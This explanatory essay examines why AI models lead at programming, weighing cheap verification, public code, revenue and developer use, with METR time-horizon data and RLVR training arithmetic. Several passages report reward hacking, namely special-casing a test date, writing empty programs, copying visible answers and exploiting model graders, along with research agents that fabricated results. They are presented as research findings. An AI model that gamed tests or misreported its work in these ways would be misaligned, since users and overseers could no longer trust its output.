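# Why AI is ahead in coding: cheap verification, revenue, public data or developers' own use

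## How AI models learn to program, and how far ahead programming is

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. These models became useful for writing software sooner than for most other professional work, and they have kept improving at it quickly. Companies now sell them as coding agents, which read and edit a project's files, run commands and keep working until they finish the job. The strongest agents of late 2026 can complete programming tasks that would take a skilled person about a week.

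This lead has four possible explanations, which could all be true. Code is easy to check, because a computer can run it and test whether it works, and this lets developers train models on it at enormous scale. Models also have a great deal of public code to learn from. Customers pay for programming help, which gives companies a reason to invest in it. And the people who build AI write code themselves, so they run into a model's programming failures in their daily work and know how to fix them. People disagree about how much each explanation matters, and the answer is important because other kinds of work have only some of these advantages.

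### How a model learns to fix a bug

Training starts with pretraining, in which developers collect text from the web, books and public code, cut it into short pieces called tokens, and have the model predict each token from the ones before it. After each round of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to give the actual next tokens a slightly higher probability. After trillions of tokens, the model can finish a half-written function because its training text contained thousands of similar ones. It has learned what code usually looks like, including common mistakes.

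In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and is adjusted according to its score on each attempt. Suppose a program that counts the days between two dates comes out one day short whenever 29 February falls between them. To turn this bug into training material, an engineer needs a copy of the unrepaired program, a written description of the bug, an isolated computer on which the model can edit and run code, and some tests. One test checks that the program counts exactly 2 days from 28 February to 1 March 2024. Others check ordinary dates, to catch a repair that breaks something else. Together these make up a training environment, and the tests are its verifier, the part that determines whether the model's work is good.

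The model now attempts the repair, say, eight times, and the attempts differ because its output is partly random. Two of them pass every test and score 1; the other six score 0. In a common version of the method, the training program subtracts the group's average score, here 0.25, from each score, so the successful attempts get +0.75 and the failures get −0.25. It then adjusts the parameters to make the steps in the successful attempts a little more probable and the steps in the failed ones a little less. Nobody has to show the model the right repair. If all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task, so developers need a steady supply of tasks that the model solves only some of the time. When the scores come from an automatic check like this one, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards,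 or RLVR.

The tests take seconds to run, cost almost nothing, and work as well on the millionth attempt as on the first. Business strategy has no such tests, so a company training a model on it must pay people to grade the attempts or use another model, which makes mistakes of its own. Software tests have gaps too. A model could add a special rule for 28 February 2024, pass that test, and earn full marks without fixing the bug, which researchers call reward hacking. A project's maintainers might also reject code that passes without such a trick.

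Each explanation for the lead applies to a different part of this process. Public code provides text for pretraining. Easy verification makes the later practice practical. Revenue pays for environments and computing time, and developers' own use of the models affects which failings they notice and therefore which environments they build next. Public data and easy verification overlap, though, because public code repositories often include tests and records of past bug fixes, which engineers can turn into training environments.

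### Three meanings of "ahead"

People who say AI is "ahead" in coding may mean any of three things. The first is ability, or how hard a programming task a model can complete compared with tasks in other fields. The second is the rate of improvement, which can be the same in two fields even when ability differs widely. The third is adoption, or how many people use AI for the work and how much they pay for it.

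Within a single product, programming can lead in number of users but trail in growth, as one might expect of the field that started first. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had more than 5 million weekly users in June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). Software developers were still the largest group. Other office workers made up about 20% of users, but their number was growing more than three times as fast. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, also found the fastest growth outside software development, in a half-year when total active users rose more than fivefold.

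An explanation of one kind of lead may not explain the others. A large stock of public code could have given AI a head start in programming without making it improve faster there than in other fields. Customers' willingness to pay explains revenue almost by definition, but it explains ability only if the money buys better training. The causation can also run the other way, since people pay for tools that already work. Much of the argument about coding confuses these kinds of lead, usually by treating a lead in revenue as a lead in ability.

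### Measuring ability in hours of human work

To compare levels across fields one needs a common unit. The best-known candidate comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's 50% time horizon, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it, is the length of task at which the model has an even chance of success, where length means the time a human expert needs. The time the model takes is a separate matter and usually much shorter. METR pays skilled engineers to do most of the tasks, averages their successful times, runs each model on every task several times, and fits a curve. In simplified form the curve is:

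log-odds of success = β × log₂(h / t)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, h is the model's horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and the model has a 50% chance of success. On METR's original software tasks, β averaged about 0.6, so doubling the length of a task multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8, and a model's horizon at 80% reliability is only about a fifth of its horizon at 50%.

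METR put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5, the task length at which it has an even chance of success, at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The even chance therefore depends partly on which tasks are tested.

METR first applied the method in March 2025, only to software and research tasks, and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months from 2024. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* examined whether software was a special case. METR ran almost no new experiments for it and used nine existing benchmarks for which many models had public scores and human completion times could be estimated. METR fitted both h and β where scores existed for single tasks or difficulty levels.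 Where a benchmark offered only one overall percentage, METR assumed a β of 0.6 and solved for the horizon that would produce that percentage. The human times were often rough. METR inferred them from the length of the exam for one mathematics contest, and from the length of recorded demonstrations for a computer-use benchmark.

Programming, mathematics contests and difficult science questions all had horizons of about 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every 2 to 6 months. The horizon for one set of contest problems doubled in about three months. Horizons for visual computer use, in which a model operates websites and desktop programs much as a person would, were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. A fifty-fold gap is between five and six doublings, which would take nearly two years at four months each. This matches METR's judgment of how far behind computer use was.

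METR needed a separate method for Tesla's self-driving software, because driving has no list of tasks to pass or fail. It estimated that the software's horizon doubled about 0.6 times a year. At that pace, a horizon grows a little more than twofold in two years, compared with 64-fold at a doubling time of four months.

METR warned that any single result in the comparison was noisy, and some results have specific problems. The OSWorld paper, which introduced one of the computer-use benchmarks, traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, so part of that gap may have had more to do with perception than with reasoning. The method didn't work for questions about videos, because longer videos were barely harder for the models. Still, large differences between fields have also appeared outside benchmarks for screens and text. A lead researcher on METR's original study later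 estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world, at a time when a related model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a software horizon of nearly five hours.

### The picture at the end of 2026

Models soon became too good at software tasks for the test. The suite that METR (2026) introduced in January had 228 tasks, only 31 of them eight hours or longer, and by May METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced METR's replacement in November, with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon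 doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A work week is about 24 times the horizon of early 2025, which was roughly 100 minutes.

The growth rate is more reliable than the week-long time horizon. Most human times in the new suite are estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's published data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carrying the uncertainty about human times through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

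Ratios between horizons can also mislead because equal ratios don't always reflect equal differences in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that for AI models it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. In 2025, the horizon for computer use was about two minutes, at the bottom of that flat range. If the same pattern holds outside software, which Fithian did not test, the fifty-fold gap made computer use look further behind than it was.

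The November results are much weaker on tasks where answers can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of METR's new tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did reach a rating of "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, while models a year earlier had been clearly below it. But METR's Matt Putz expects that trends will remain hard to establish with so few tasks of this sort. Evaluation design is also close to software work, so the weak result there fits better with a contrast between work that a machine can and cannot check than with one between programming and everything else.

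Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave AI agents real freelance projects from several sectors and measured how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. If we apply METR's formula to these scores, using the software value of β and treating all the projects as equally long, the rise to 41.3% amounts to about five and a half doublings in a little over a year, and the rise to 21% to about four. This estimate is crude, but it gives no sign that AI is improving more slowly at this broader range of work than at software.

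Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six recent models on its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 points in the hand grading, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They came closest to Epoch's standard on a more narrowly defined task, analysing a data centre, where two Claude models reached the level of a contractor.

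### Why benchmarks favour checkable work

Benchmarks are a skewed sample of work. Every model has to be scored on every task, often many times, so benchmark designers choose tasks that are cheap to run and grade. Developers can also train models most easily on these tasks. An author at METR points out that anything a program can grade can become a training environment, so an evaluator who wants a gradable test that does not overstate the models' abilities has to build more realistic tasks than the AI companies do. Designers also tend to pick tasks that models cannot do yet but might do within a year or two, which steers them towards fields where models are about to improve. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, hardly appear in the nine benchmarks that METR compared.

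Cheap verification affects both what developers can train on and what researchers can measure, which makes the four explanations harder to test. Even if work that is hard to grade automatically were improving as fast as code, a chart of benchmark scores would mostly show progress in checkable fields. A close match between benchmark progress and cheap verification is therefore weak evidence that verification caused the progress.

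Coding agents do better on tests than in practice. METR found that their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. AI companies have begun to publish figures on the tasks their own staff give to agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers this work at OpenAI, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main numbers. On research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents finished 46% without human intervention in October 2026, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied widely with the kind of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

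Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes such figures as proof that the benchmark trend misleads. Naam calculates that, at 80% reliability, estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times that in Google's, and that the gap is widening. However, Naam's estimates carry additional error because they are derived from the models' scores on Epoch's index, not measured by METR.

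OpenAI's percentages can also be read more hopefully. With METR's formula, the October figures put the 50% horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks at between two and three hours, perhaps a fifteenth of the work-week horizon on METR's suite. But the horizon on OpenAI's tasks doubled roughly twice in the seven months from March to October, which is close to METR's own rate. Naam looked at a stricter level of reliability and a shorter period, June to October, so both readings may be right. On either reading, benchmarks greatly overstate how well AI programs in practice, but it is much less clear whether they also overstate how fast it is improving.

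Adjusting programming's measured performance downward shrinks its lead only if other fields need a smaller adjustment, and for most fields there isn't enough data to tell. The measurements do support a lead in level of ability. In 2025, programming was about two years ahead of computer use. In late 2026 it was also plainly ahead of judgment-heavy work, though nobody can yet say by how many years. Driving is the only field that has clearly improved more slowly than programming. AI adoption is growing faster in other office work than in programming, but from a smaller base. Mathematics was level with programming in METR's comparison and was improving at least as fast on contest problems, so any explanation of the lead that relies on something peculiar to programming must also account for mathematics.

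## The case that cheap verification explains the lead

A computer can check mathematical work by comparing a contest answer with the answer key or going through a formal proof line by line, much as it can check a program by running tests. Cheap verification therefore explains why AI's progress in mathematics has kept pace with its progress in programming, which an explanation specific to software cannot.

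The best-known statement of this position is *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, a July 2025 essay by the AI researcher Jason Wei. Wei points out that many tasks are much harder to do than to check. Solving a Sudoku puzzle takes a lot of trial and error, but anyone can check a finished grid in a minute. Other tasks are harder to check, such as proposing a diet of bison and broccoli, which takes a moment, while finding out whether it is good for people takes years. Wei concludes that the ease of training AI to do a task "is proportional to how verifiable the task is", and predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check.

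### What makes a task easy to check

Wei lists five conditions. People must agree on what a good solution is, which Wei calls objective truth. A check must take no more than a few seconds, and many checks must be able to run at once. The result must closely match the real quality of the solution. The score should also be graded, so that it ranks better attempts above worse ones.

Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI, reached a similar list in *Verifiability* in November 2025 by asking how far an AI can "practice" a task. The environment has to be resettable, so the model can start again; efficient, so it can make many attempts; and rewardable, so an automatic process can score each one. He writes that hand-written programs automated work people could specify step by step, such as bookkeeping, while trained networks automate work people can verify.

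Resetting is the one condition Wei leaves out, and code meets it unusually well. Software can restore a project's files exactly in seconds, whereas a shop manager can't rerun last month with different prices. But coding tasks vary widely in how well they meet the other conditions. The table compares fixing the leap-year bug from the earlier example with redesigning a large program to make it easier to maintain.

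| Condition | Fixing the leap-year bug | Redesigning a large program |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Yes, the calendar settles it | Partly, since engineers disagree about good design |
| Fast to check | Seconds | Minutes or hours for tests, years for maintainability |
| Many checks at once | Yes | Yes for tests, no for expert review |
| Low noise | Mostly, though tests miss some errors | No, because tests measure behaviour and not design |
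| Graded score | Partly, as the share of tests passed | Partly, if experts rank the designs |
| Resettable | Yes | Yes for the files, no for the years of use |
| Automatic score | Yes | Only for what the tests cover |

One of Wei's own examples has this problem. Wei argues that the code behind Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, but any layperson can quickly check whether the site works. A layperson can see that the photos load, but it is much harder to tell whether strangers can read private messages, or whether next year's engineers will be able to change the code without breaking it.

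People can also make a task easier to check by writing an answer key or tests in advance. One good set of tests can then grade millions of attempts. Companies pay for much of this preparation, so the verification explanation depends partly on revenue.

### One training step, with numbers

Developers often use an algorithm called group-relative policy optimization, or GRPO, for this training. In the simple version described earlier, the training program subtracts the group's average score from the score of each attempt. The original formula, from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), also divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are:

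advantage = (score − mean score) / standard deviation

If two of eight attempts at the leap-year bug pass, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each pass then gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If only one attempt passes, its advantage is about +2.65, so a rare success has more influence than a common one.

The score doesn't show which step fixed the bug, so the training program gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. A pointless detour in a passing attempt therefore also becomes a little more likely. Over many attempts these effects tend to cancel out, because the same detours turn up in failures too. The program also limits how far each update can go. *Where Groups Split* (2026) describes a recent set-up with eight attempts per task, in which changing a token's probability by more than 20% in one update brings no extra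 benefit. A small penalty also helps keep the model close to where it started.

When all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, the scores have no spread and the formula would divide zero by zero, so programmers set the advantage to zero. The model learns nothing from such a group, as in the simple version, but *ReToolSQL* (2026), a paper on training models to write database queries, points out that the attempts take just as much compute. If a model solves a task 1% of the time, all eight attempts will fail in 92% of groups.

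A common remedy, from *DAPO* (2025), is to train only on groups that contain both passes and failures. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) works out what this costs. If the model solves a task with probability p, the average number of attempts it needs to produce at least one pass and one failure is:

1 / (p(1 − p)) − 1

That comes to 3 attempts when p is 50%, about 10 when it is 10%, and 100 when it is 1%, so the tasks at the edge of a model's ability need the most checking. *ReToolSQL* generates and checks 192 attempts for each training group, which has a target size of 16. Checking doesn't help with a task that the model never solves, which is one reason pretraining on public code matters.

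### What the checks cost

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero on mathematics, coding and logic problems. The training used 512 scored attempts per step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. The model's score on AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

A much smaller training run might produce 150,000 programs. If a machine takes ten seconds to check each one and costs ten cents an hour, checking them all would take about 417 hours and cost about $42. A thousand such machines would finish in 25 minutes. If an expert instead spends ten minutes on each program and charges $100 an hour, the work would take 25,000 hours and cost $2.5 million. These rates are assumptions, but changing any one of them by a factor of ten would still leave a large gap. At the same expert rates,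 grading DeepSeek's 5.3 million attempts would cost about $89 million and take one person 440 working years.

Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* that the time human grading takes may be a bigger problem than its cost, because AI companies have plenty of money. Harder tasks also need more specialised graders, who are scarce. Toner writes that when grading is automatic, the main limit on training is computing power, and companies can buy more of it. Toner also mentions revenue and the companies' in-house expertise as reasons for the focus on code, but calls grading at scale the primary one.

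Comparing software tests with human experts overstates the tests' price advantage, though, because no company would pay people to grade five million attempts when another AI model could do it for far less. The advantage of tests over an AI grader has more to do with accuracy than price.

The speed of checking matters even within programming. In early 2025 DeepSeek's finished R1 model ranked above 96% of human contestants on Codeforces, a programming contest site where problems are short and tests run quickly. On larger software-engineering tasks, the tests took so long that DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports no great improvement on them over the company's previous model. Slow checks are a plausible reason, but those tasks also require a model to navigate a large project.

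### Checking while the agent works

Cheap verification also helps after training is over. A coding agent that has to fix the leap-year bug can write a test that reproduces it, try a repair, read the error message and try again. This process doesn't change the model's parameters. It would help even a model that had never had reinforcement learning on code, but only while the agent can run programs.

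Suppose a model gets a task right on 25% of its attempts, and each attempt is independent. If it tries eight times and a perfect test picks out a correct attempt, it succeeds 90% of the time, compared with 25% if it chooses among its attempts at random. Toner notes that OpenAI's o3 model scored 88% on ARC-AGI, a hard puzzle benchmark, after making 1,024 attempts at each problem. OpenAI did not disclose how it chose the answer to submit. Wei's favourite example is Google's AlphaEvolve, which uses a language model to propose solutions, scores them automatically and builds on the best. It has worked on problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven smaller ones.

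Where there is no test, a model can sometimes generate several answers and choose the most common one, which raised R1-Zero's AIME score from 77.9% to 86.7%. This doesn't work for tasks such as writing a business plan, where no two answers will match. An agent can also write its own tests, but they may repeat the errors in its code. A model that wrongly treats February 2024 as having 28 days will probably make the same mistake in both its fix and its test.

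Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) may achieve much the same thing as giving a model more attempts. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu et al., 2025) reviews studies that gave models without RLVR as many attempts as models trained with it. The gaps between them often shrank, and some disappeared. One interpretation is that RLVR mostly teaches a model to give on its first try an answer it could already have found in a hundred. But the paper also cites longer training runs that produced solutions the original model seemed unable to reach at all, so the question is open. If that interpretation is right, cheap verification still matters a lot, since something has to pick the good attempt out of the hundred, but pretraining deserves more credit for making the model able to produce it.

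### Is it a law?

Wei gives no unit for verifiability, no way to combine the five conditions into one number, and no data on how fast models learn more and less verifiable tasks, so "proportional" is a figure of speech. Wei's evidence is that most of AI's benchmarks have been easy to check and that AI has solved most of them so far. But Wei also observes that hard-to-check benchmarks would struggle to become popular, so the popular ones would appear to support the law even if it were false.

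There are also tasks that are very easy to check but impossible to learn, such as guessing a random 20-character password. Everyone agrees on the right answer, a machine can check millions of guesses, and the check is never wrong. Training still doesn't help, because a wrong guess contains no hint about a better one. Wei could reply that the task fails the condition about graded scores, or that it isn't "possible to solve" in the intended sense. Both replies are fair, but they make the law a much weaker claim. Easy checking makes large-scale practice possible, but how much a model learns from it depends on the task.

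A research example supports the same conclusion. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI agents to invent a training technique that would match the improvement from a recent human paper the agents had never seen. Although the improvement was measurable, the best agents reached only 15% of it, even after running experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. A defender of the law can say that such experiments are too slow and expensive to count as easy checks. This is true, and it shows how much the law depends on its condition about speed.

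Verifiers also make mistakes, and the mistakes do more damage on harder tasks. Suppose a set of tests misses one in ten failures. If a model's work is right 25% of the time, about 77% of the attempts that pass are correct. If it is right only 2% of the time, the figure falls to 17% with the same tests, so five out of six rewards go to bad work. Training makes the problem worse because it makes whatever passes more common. A special rule for 28 February 2024 might start as a rare accident and end up as the model's usual approach.

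Even an accurate verifier can encourage bad habits that it doesn't measure. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, a model loses nothing by guessing. Tu and colleagues report that on one set of factual questions, DeepSeek's earlier V3 model left 480 unanswered, while R1 left only 81. R1 was more accurate than V3 on the questions both attempted, but its accuracy was modest on those that only R1 attempted.

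### Where else can machines grade the work?

Toner asks where else developers can automatically grade answers to hard problems, and how much the skills that models gain in those areas will carry over to other work. Whether the rest of office work follows programming depends on the answers.

Toner argues that being easy to verify differs from having a definite answer. Whether a reaction will produce a particular chemical has a definite answer, but finding it takes a laboratory experiment. A poem that has to meet a list of formal constraints has no single right answer, yet a program can check many such constraints instantly. The distinction matters for predictions about AI because many factual questions in medicine and business have definite answers that are hard to verify.

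Developers mainly hope to widen the range of tasks that can be checked by using model graders, which are AI models that score another model's work. These can work well on questions with known answers. In *RLPR*, Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025) did without a separate grader. They attached the known correct answer to a model's written reasoning and used the average probability that the same model gave to that answer as the score, since good reasoning makes the right answer look more likely. They trained a small model on 77,000 questions outside mathematics, and its average on four general reasoning tests rose from 44.9 to 56.1. A similar model trained with a specialised model grader reached 54.8, and one trained with hand-written checking rules reached 54.7. So an exact checker may not be essential, at least for short answers. But the method requires a known correct answer, which tasks such as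 planning next year's business strategy don't have.

Model graders have a worse record on work without known answers. DeepSeek did not use them for mathematics and code, because models learned to exploit them in large-scale training. In the final stage of training R1, it used them for only the last 400 steps because longer use could lead to reward hacking, according to *DeepSeek-R1*. R1-Zero had trained against fixed rules for 26 times as long. Tu and colleagues write that small changes in set-up, such as the order of the options, can shift a model grader's scores by as much as the improvements researchers report. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), which used an AI reviewer to score AI-written papers, concludes that the reviewer's verdicts "cannot be trusted in isolation".

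A detailed checklist, or rubric, can make graders more reliable. In *Into the Unknown*, Welleck (2026) worked with scientists at US national laboratories, who proposed follow-ups to existing papers and listed the conditions each follow-up had to meet. Nine AI agents wrote 15 papers each. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that didn't match its own records. The rubrics make it possible to grade open-ended research, and perhaps to train AI on it. But a grader that read only the finished papers might have rewarded many false claims.

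### How far skills spill over

Developers don't need to grade every kind of task if the skills a model learns on graded tasks carry over widely enough to others. Toner expected automatic grading to spread to a small share of the work people want from AI, with enough skills carrying over that much smaller, hand-made sets of examples would be enough for the rest. This might work because noticing a mistake, going back, and splitting a problem into parts are useful in almost all kinds of work.

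Yu and colleagues' comparison includes a version of the same small model that other researchers had trained on mathematics alone. It averaged 52.6 on the four general tests, up from 44.9. The model trained only on non-mathematical questions also improved at mathematics, going from 63.0 to 78.0 on a standard test, slightly above the 76.3 of the one trained on mathematics. However, the ordinary chat version of the model, without any of this training, averaged 52.2 on the general tests, so the mathematics training may have done little more than teach the original model to answer exam questions properly.

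DeepSeek's results are less encouraging for work that isn't an exam. A stage of reinforcement learning on checkable reasoning problems raised an intermediate version of R1 from 59.0% to 74.0% on AIME, but did little for its scores on two tests of general helpfulness, which went from 50.1 to 55.8 and from 77.0 to 73.2. Those scores reached 87.6 and 92.3 only after DeepSeek added general material and model graders. Some of that increase may be an artefact, because DeepSeek built its grader's training data with the prompt format of one of the two tests.

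Both experiments used models that are now old, and one used very small ones. The leading companies publish too little about their training for outsiders to tell how much of their models' recent progress in other office work comes from spillover. Scores on freelance projects have risen rapidly since 2025, but this could be due to spillover or to the companies training on similar projects.

### A "growing chasm"?

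Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, researchers who expect AI to transform society more slowly than many AI companies do, think spillover has been disappointing in AI research itself. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

Their main evidence is an experiment that Kapoor and Narayanan ran with a larger team, which included Toner. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original authors, who reviewed the resulting papers as they would conference submissions, gave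 them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. The agents had dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after testing them on small or artificial datasets, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in nearly all the same ways.

This experiment also poses a problem for the verification account. The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and those reviewers never recommended acceptance. They raised many of the objections that the human experts raised later. So the agents had a fairly good verifier while they worked, but it didn't help much because they responded to criticism by adding caveats and carrying on. A failed software test often points to a specific fault, whereas an agent told "Your research design is weak" still has nearly all the work to do. Training against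 such a reviewer might teach agents to respond better, but Kirgis and colleagues did not test that.

The study had only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a companion essay, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that their well-known position in this debate could have influenced the work. I doubt these problems explain such low scores. But the experiment covered only one point in time, so it can show a wide gap but not that the gap is growing. AI has been improving at other work that people judge by hand. On METR's evaluation-design task, it went from clearly below METR's standard to borderline in about a year.

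The same failures also fit a different explanation. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) argues that AI's abilities are uneven because some mental skills are hard to infer from behaviour alone, so training on records of behaviour doesn't teach them. Its examples include monitoring one's own thinking and switching flexibly between approaches, which are roughly the things the research agents did badly. If this is right, better graders might not be enough, and developers would need new kinds of training data.

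Toner has also come to put more weight on other causes. Toner's October 2025 talk, *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, still lists verification first, but adds physical work, settings where opponents try to trick the AI, and how easily a model can take in what it needs to know. A codebase is text that an agent can read, but a colleague of Toner's who manages grants at Georgetown relies on several awkward web portals, partly outdated guidance, and knowing whom to call for an exception. Even with a perfect grader for that job, an AI model would lack most of the information it needs to do it.

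## The case that abundant public code explains the lead

Programmers have put far more of their work online than grants managers have. A public code repository contains a program and usually its history. For the leap-year bug, it might hold the faulty version, a user's complaint that a hotel stay came out a day short, a discussion of the cause, the corrected lines, and a test to stop the bug from coming back. By learning to predict this text, a model learns what bugs look like and how people describe and fix them. Few other professions make such a record public. A law firm might file the final contract publicly but keep its drafts and the partner's comments private.

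The timing also favours this explanation. METR's trend for software tasks goes back to 2019, but developers took up RLVR much later. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, traces the term to Tülu 3, a training recipe published in late 2024, and says DeepSeek-R1 then made the method popular. So models improved at programming for about five years before most developers trained them this way. However, METR's trend may have sped up in 2024. Public code better explains the early lead, and verification better explains any acceleration, though companies were also using more computing power throughout.

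### How much code there is

The Stack v2 is the largest public collection of code for training models, drawn from GitHub and dozens of other sources. *Agnostics* (Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues, 2025) reports that it has about 200 GB of Python but about 2 GB each of Julia and Fortran, two languages that scientists use. Ten of its 619 languages account for more than 90% of the code. The hundredfold gap is approximate, and the percentages in the same paper imply a smaller one, with about 36 times as much Python as Julia and 51 times as much Python as Fortran.

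Models are much worse at writing code in low-resource languages, which have little public code, and developers can't easily make up for the shortage by training more on the code that exists. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which showing a model the same rare-language code more often during pretraining brought only small gains, and extra training on that code afterwards made almost no difference.

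### Why practice needs a head start

Public code also affects how much a model can learn from a verifier. A model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, so it has to succeed occasionally before practice can help. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that a group of G attempts contains at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^G

Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues measured this starting success rate for Qwen 3 4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on programming-contest problems in Fortran. It wrote 158 correct programs in roughly 170,000 attempts, so p was about 0.09%. They trained it with groups of 32 attempts, which gives each group a 1 − 0.9991^32, or about 2.8%, chance of containing at least one correct program. At the start, about 97% of groups would therefore contain no correct program and teach the model nothing.

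The table shows what happens at other starting rates, using their training set of 5,369 problems.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance that a group of 32 contains a success | Expected groups with a success, out of 5,369 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97% | about 5,200 |
| 1% | 28% | about 1,480 |
| 0.09% | 2.8% | about 150 |
| 0.001% | 0.03% | about 2 |
| 0.0001% | 0.003% | about 0.2 |

These figures assume that the success rate p is the same for every problem and doesn't change during training. In practice, successes cluster on the easiest problems, so fewer groups of attempts contain a success, but p rises as the model learns. Under the GRPO formula, one success among 32 attempts also counts for about twice as much as one among eight. A starting rate of 0.09% was enough for Qwen 3 4B to begin learning. At a rate of one in a million, about five training runs in six would end without any successes.

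Giving credit for partial success does not reliably solve this problem. When Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues rewarded programs that ran without errors but gave the wrong output, or that passed only the tests the model could see, the models were very likely to exploit these rewards, for example by writing empty programs or copying the visible answers into their code. With the normal pass-or-fail reward, two smaller models did not improve, perhaps because the problems were too hard for them. They had the same verifier as Qwen 3 4B, so the difference must come from what the models could already do.

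### Does practice create ability or draw it out?

The best-known evidence that RLVR mostly draws out ability left by pretraining comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared models before and after this training. It counted a problem as solved if any of a set number of attempts was correct. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, an original model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

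The same pattern appeared in programming, where a model is very unlikely to pass all the tests by luck. The original models could already solve nearly all the problems that the trained models solved. In one training run, the success rate on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell. Training made the model more consistent, but it lost some unusual solutions that it had occasionally found before.

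However, one of the coding models that Yue and colleagues tested started from a model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, so the "original" model contained some of the results of earlier reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues also say that more training, or tasks in which a model interacts with its surroundings over many steps, might produce new abilities. Coding agents do such multi-step tasks, so the finding may not apply to them.

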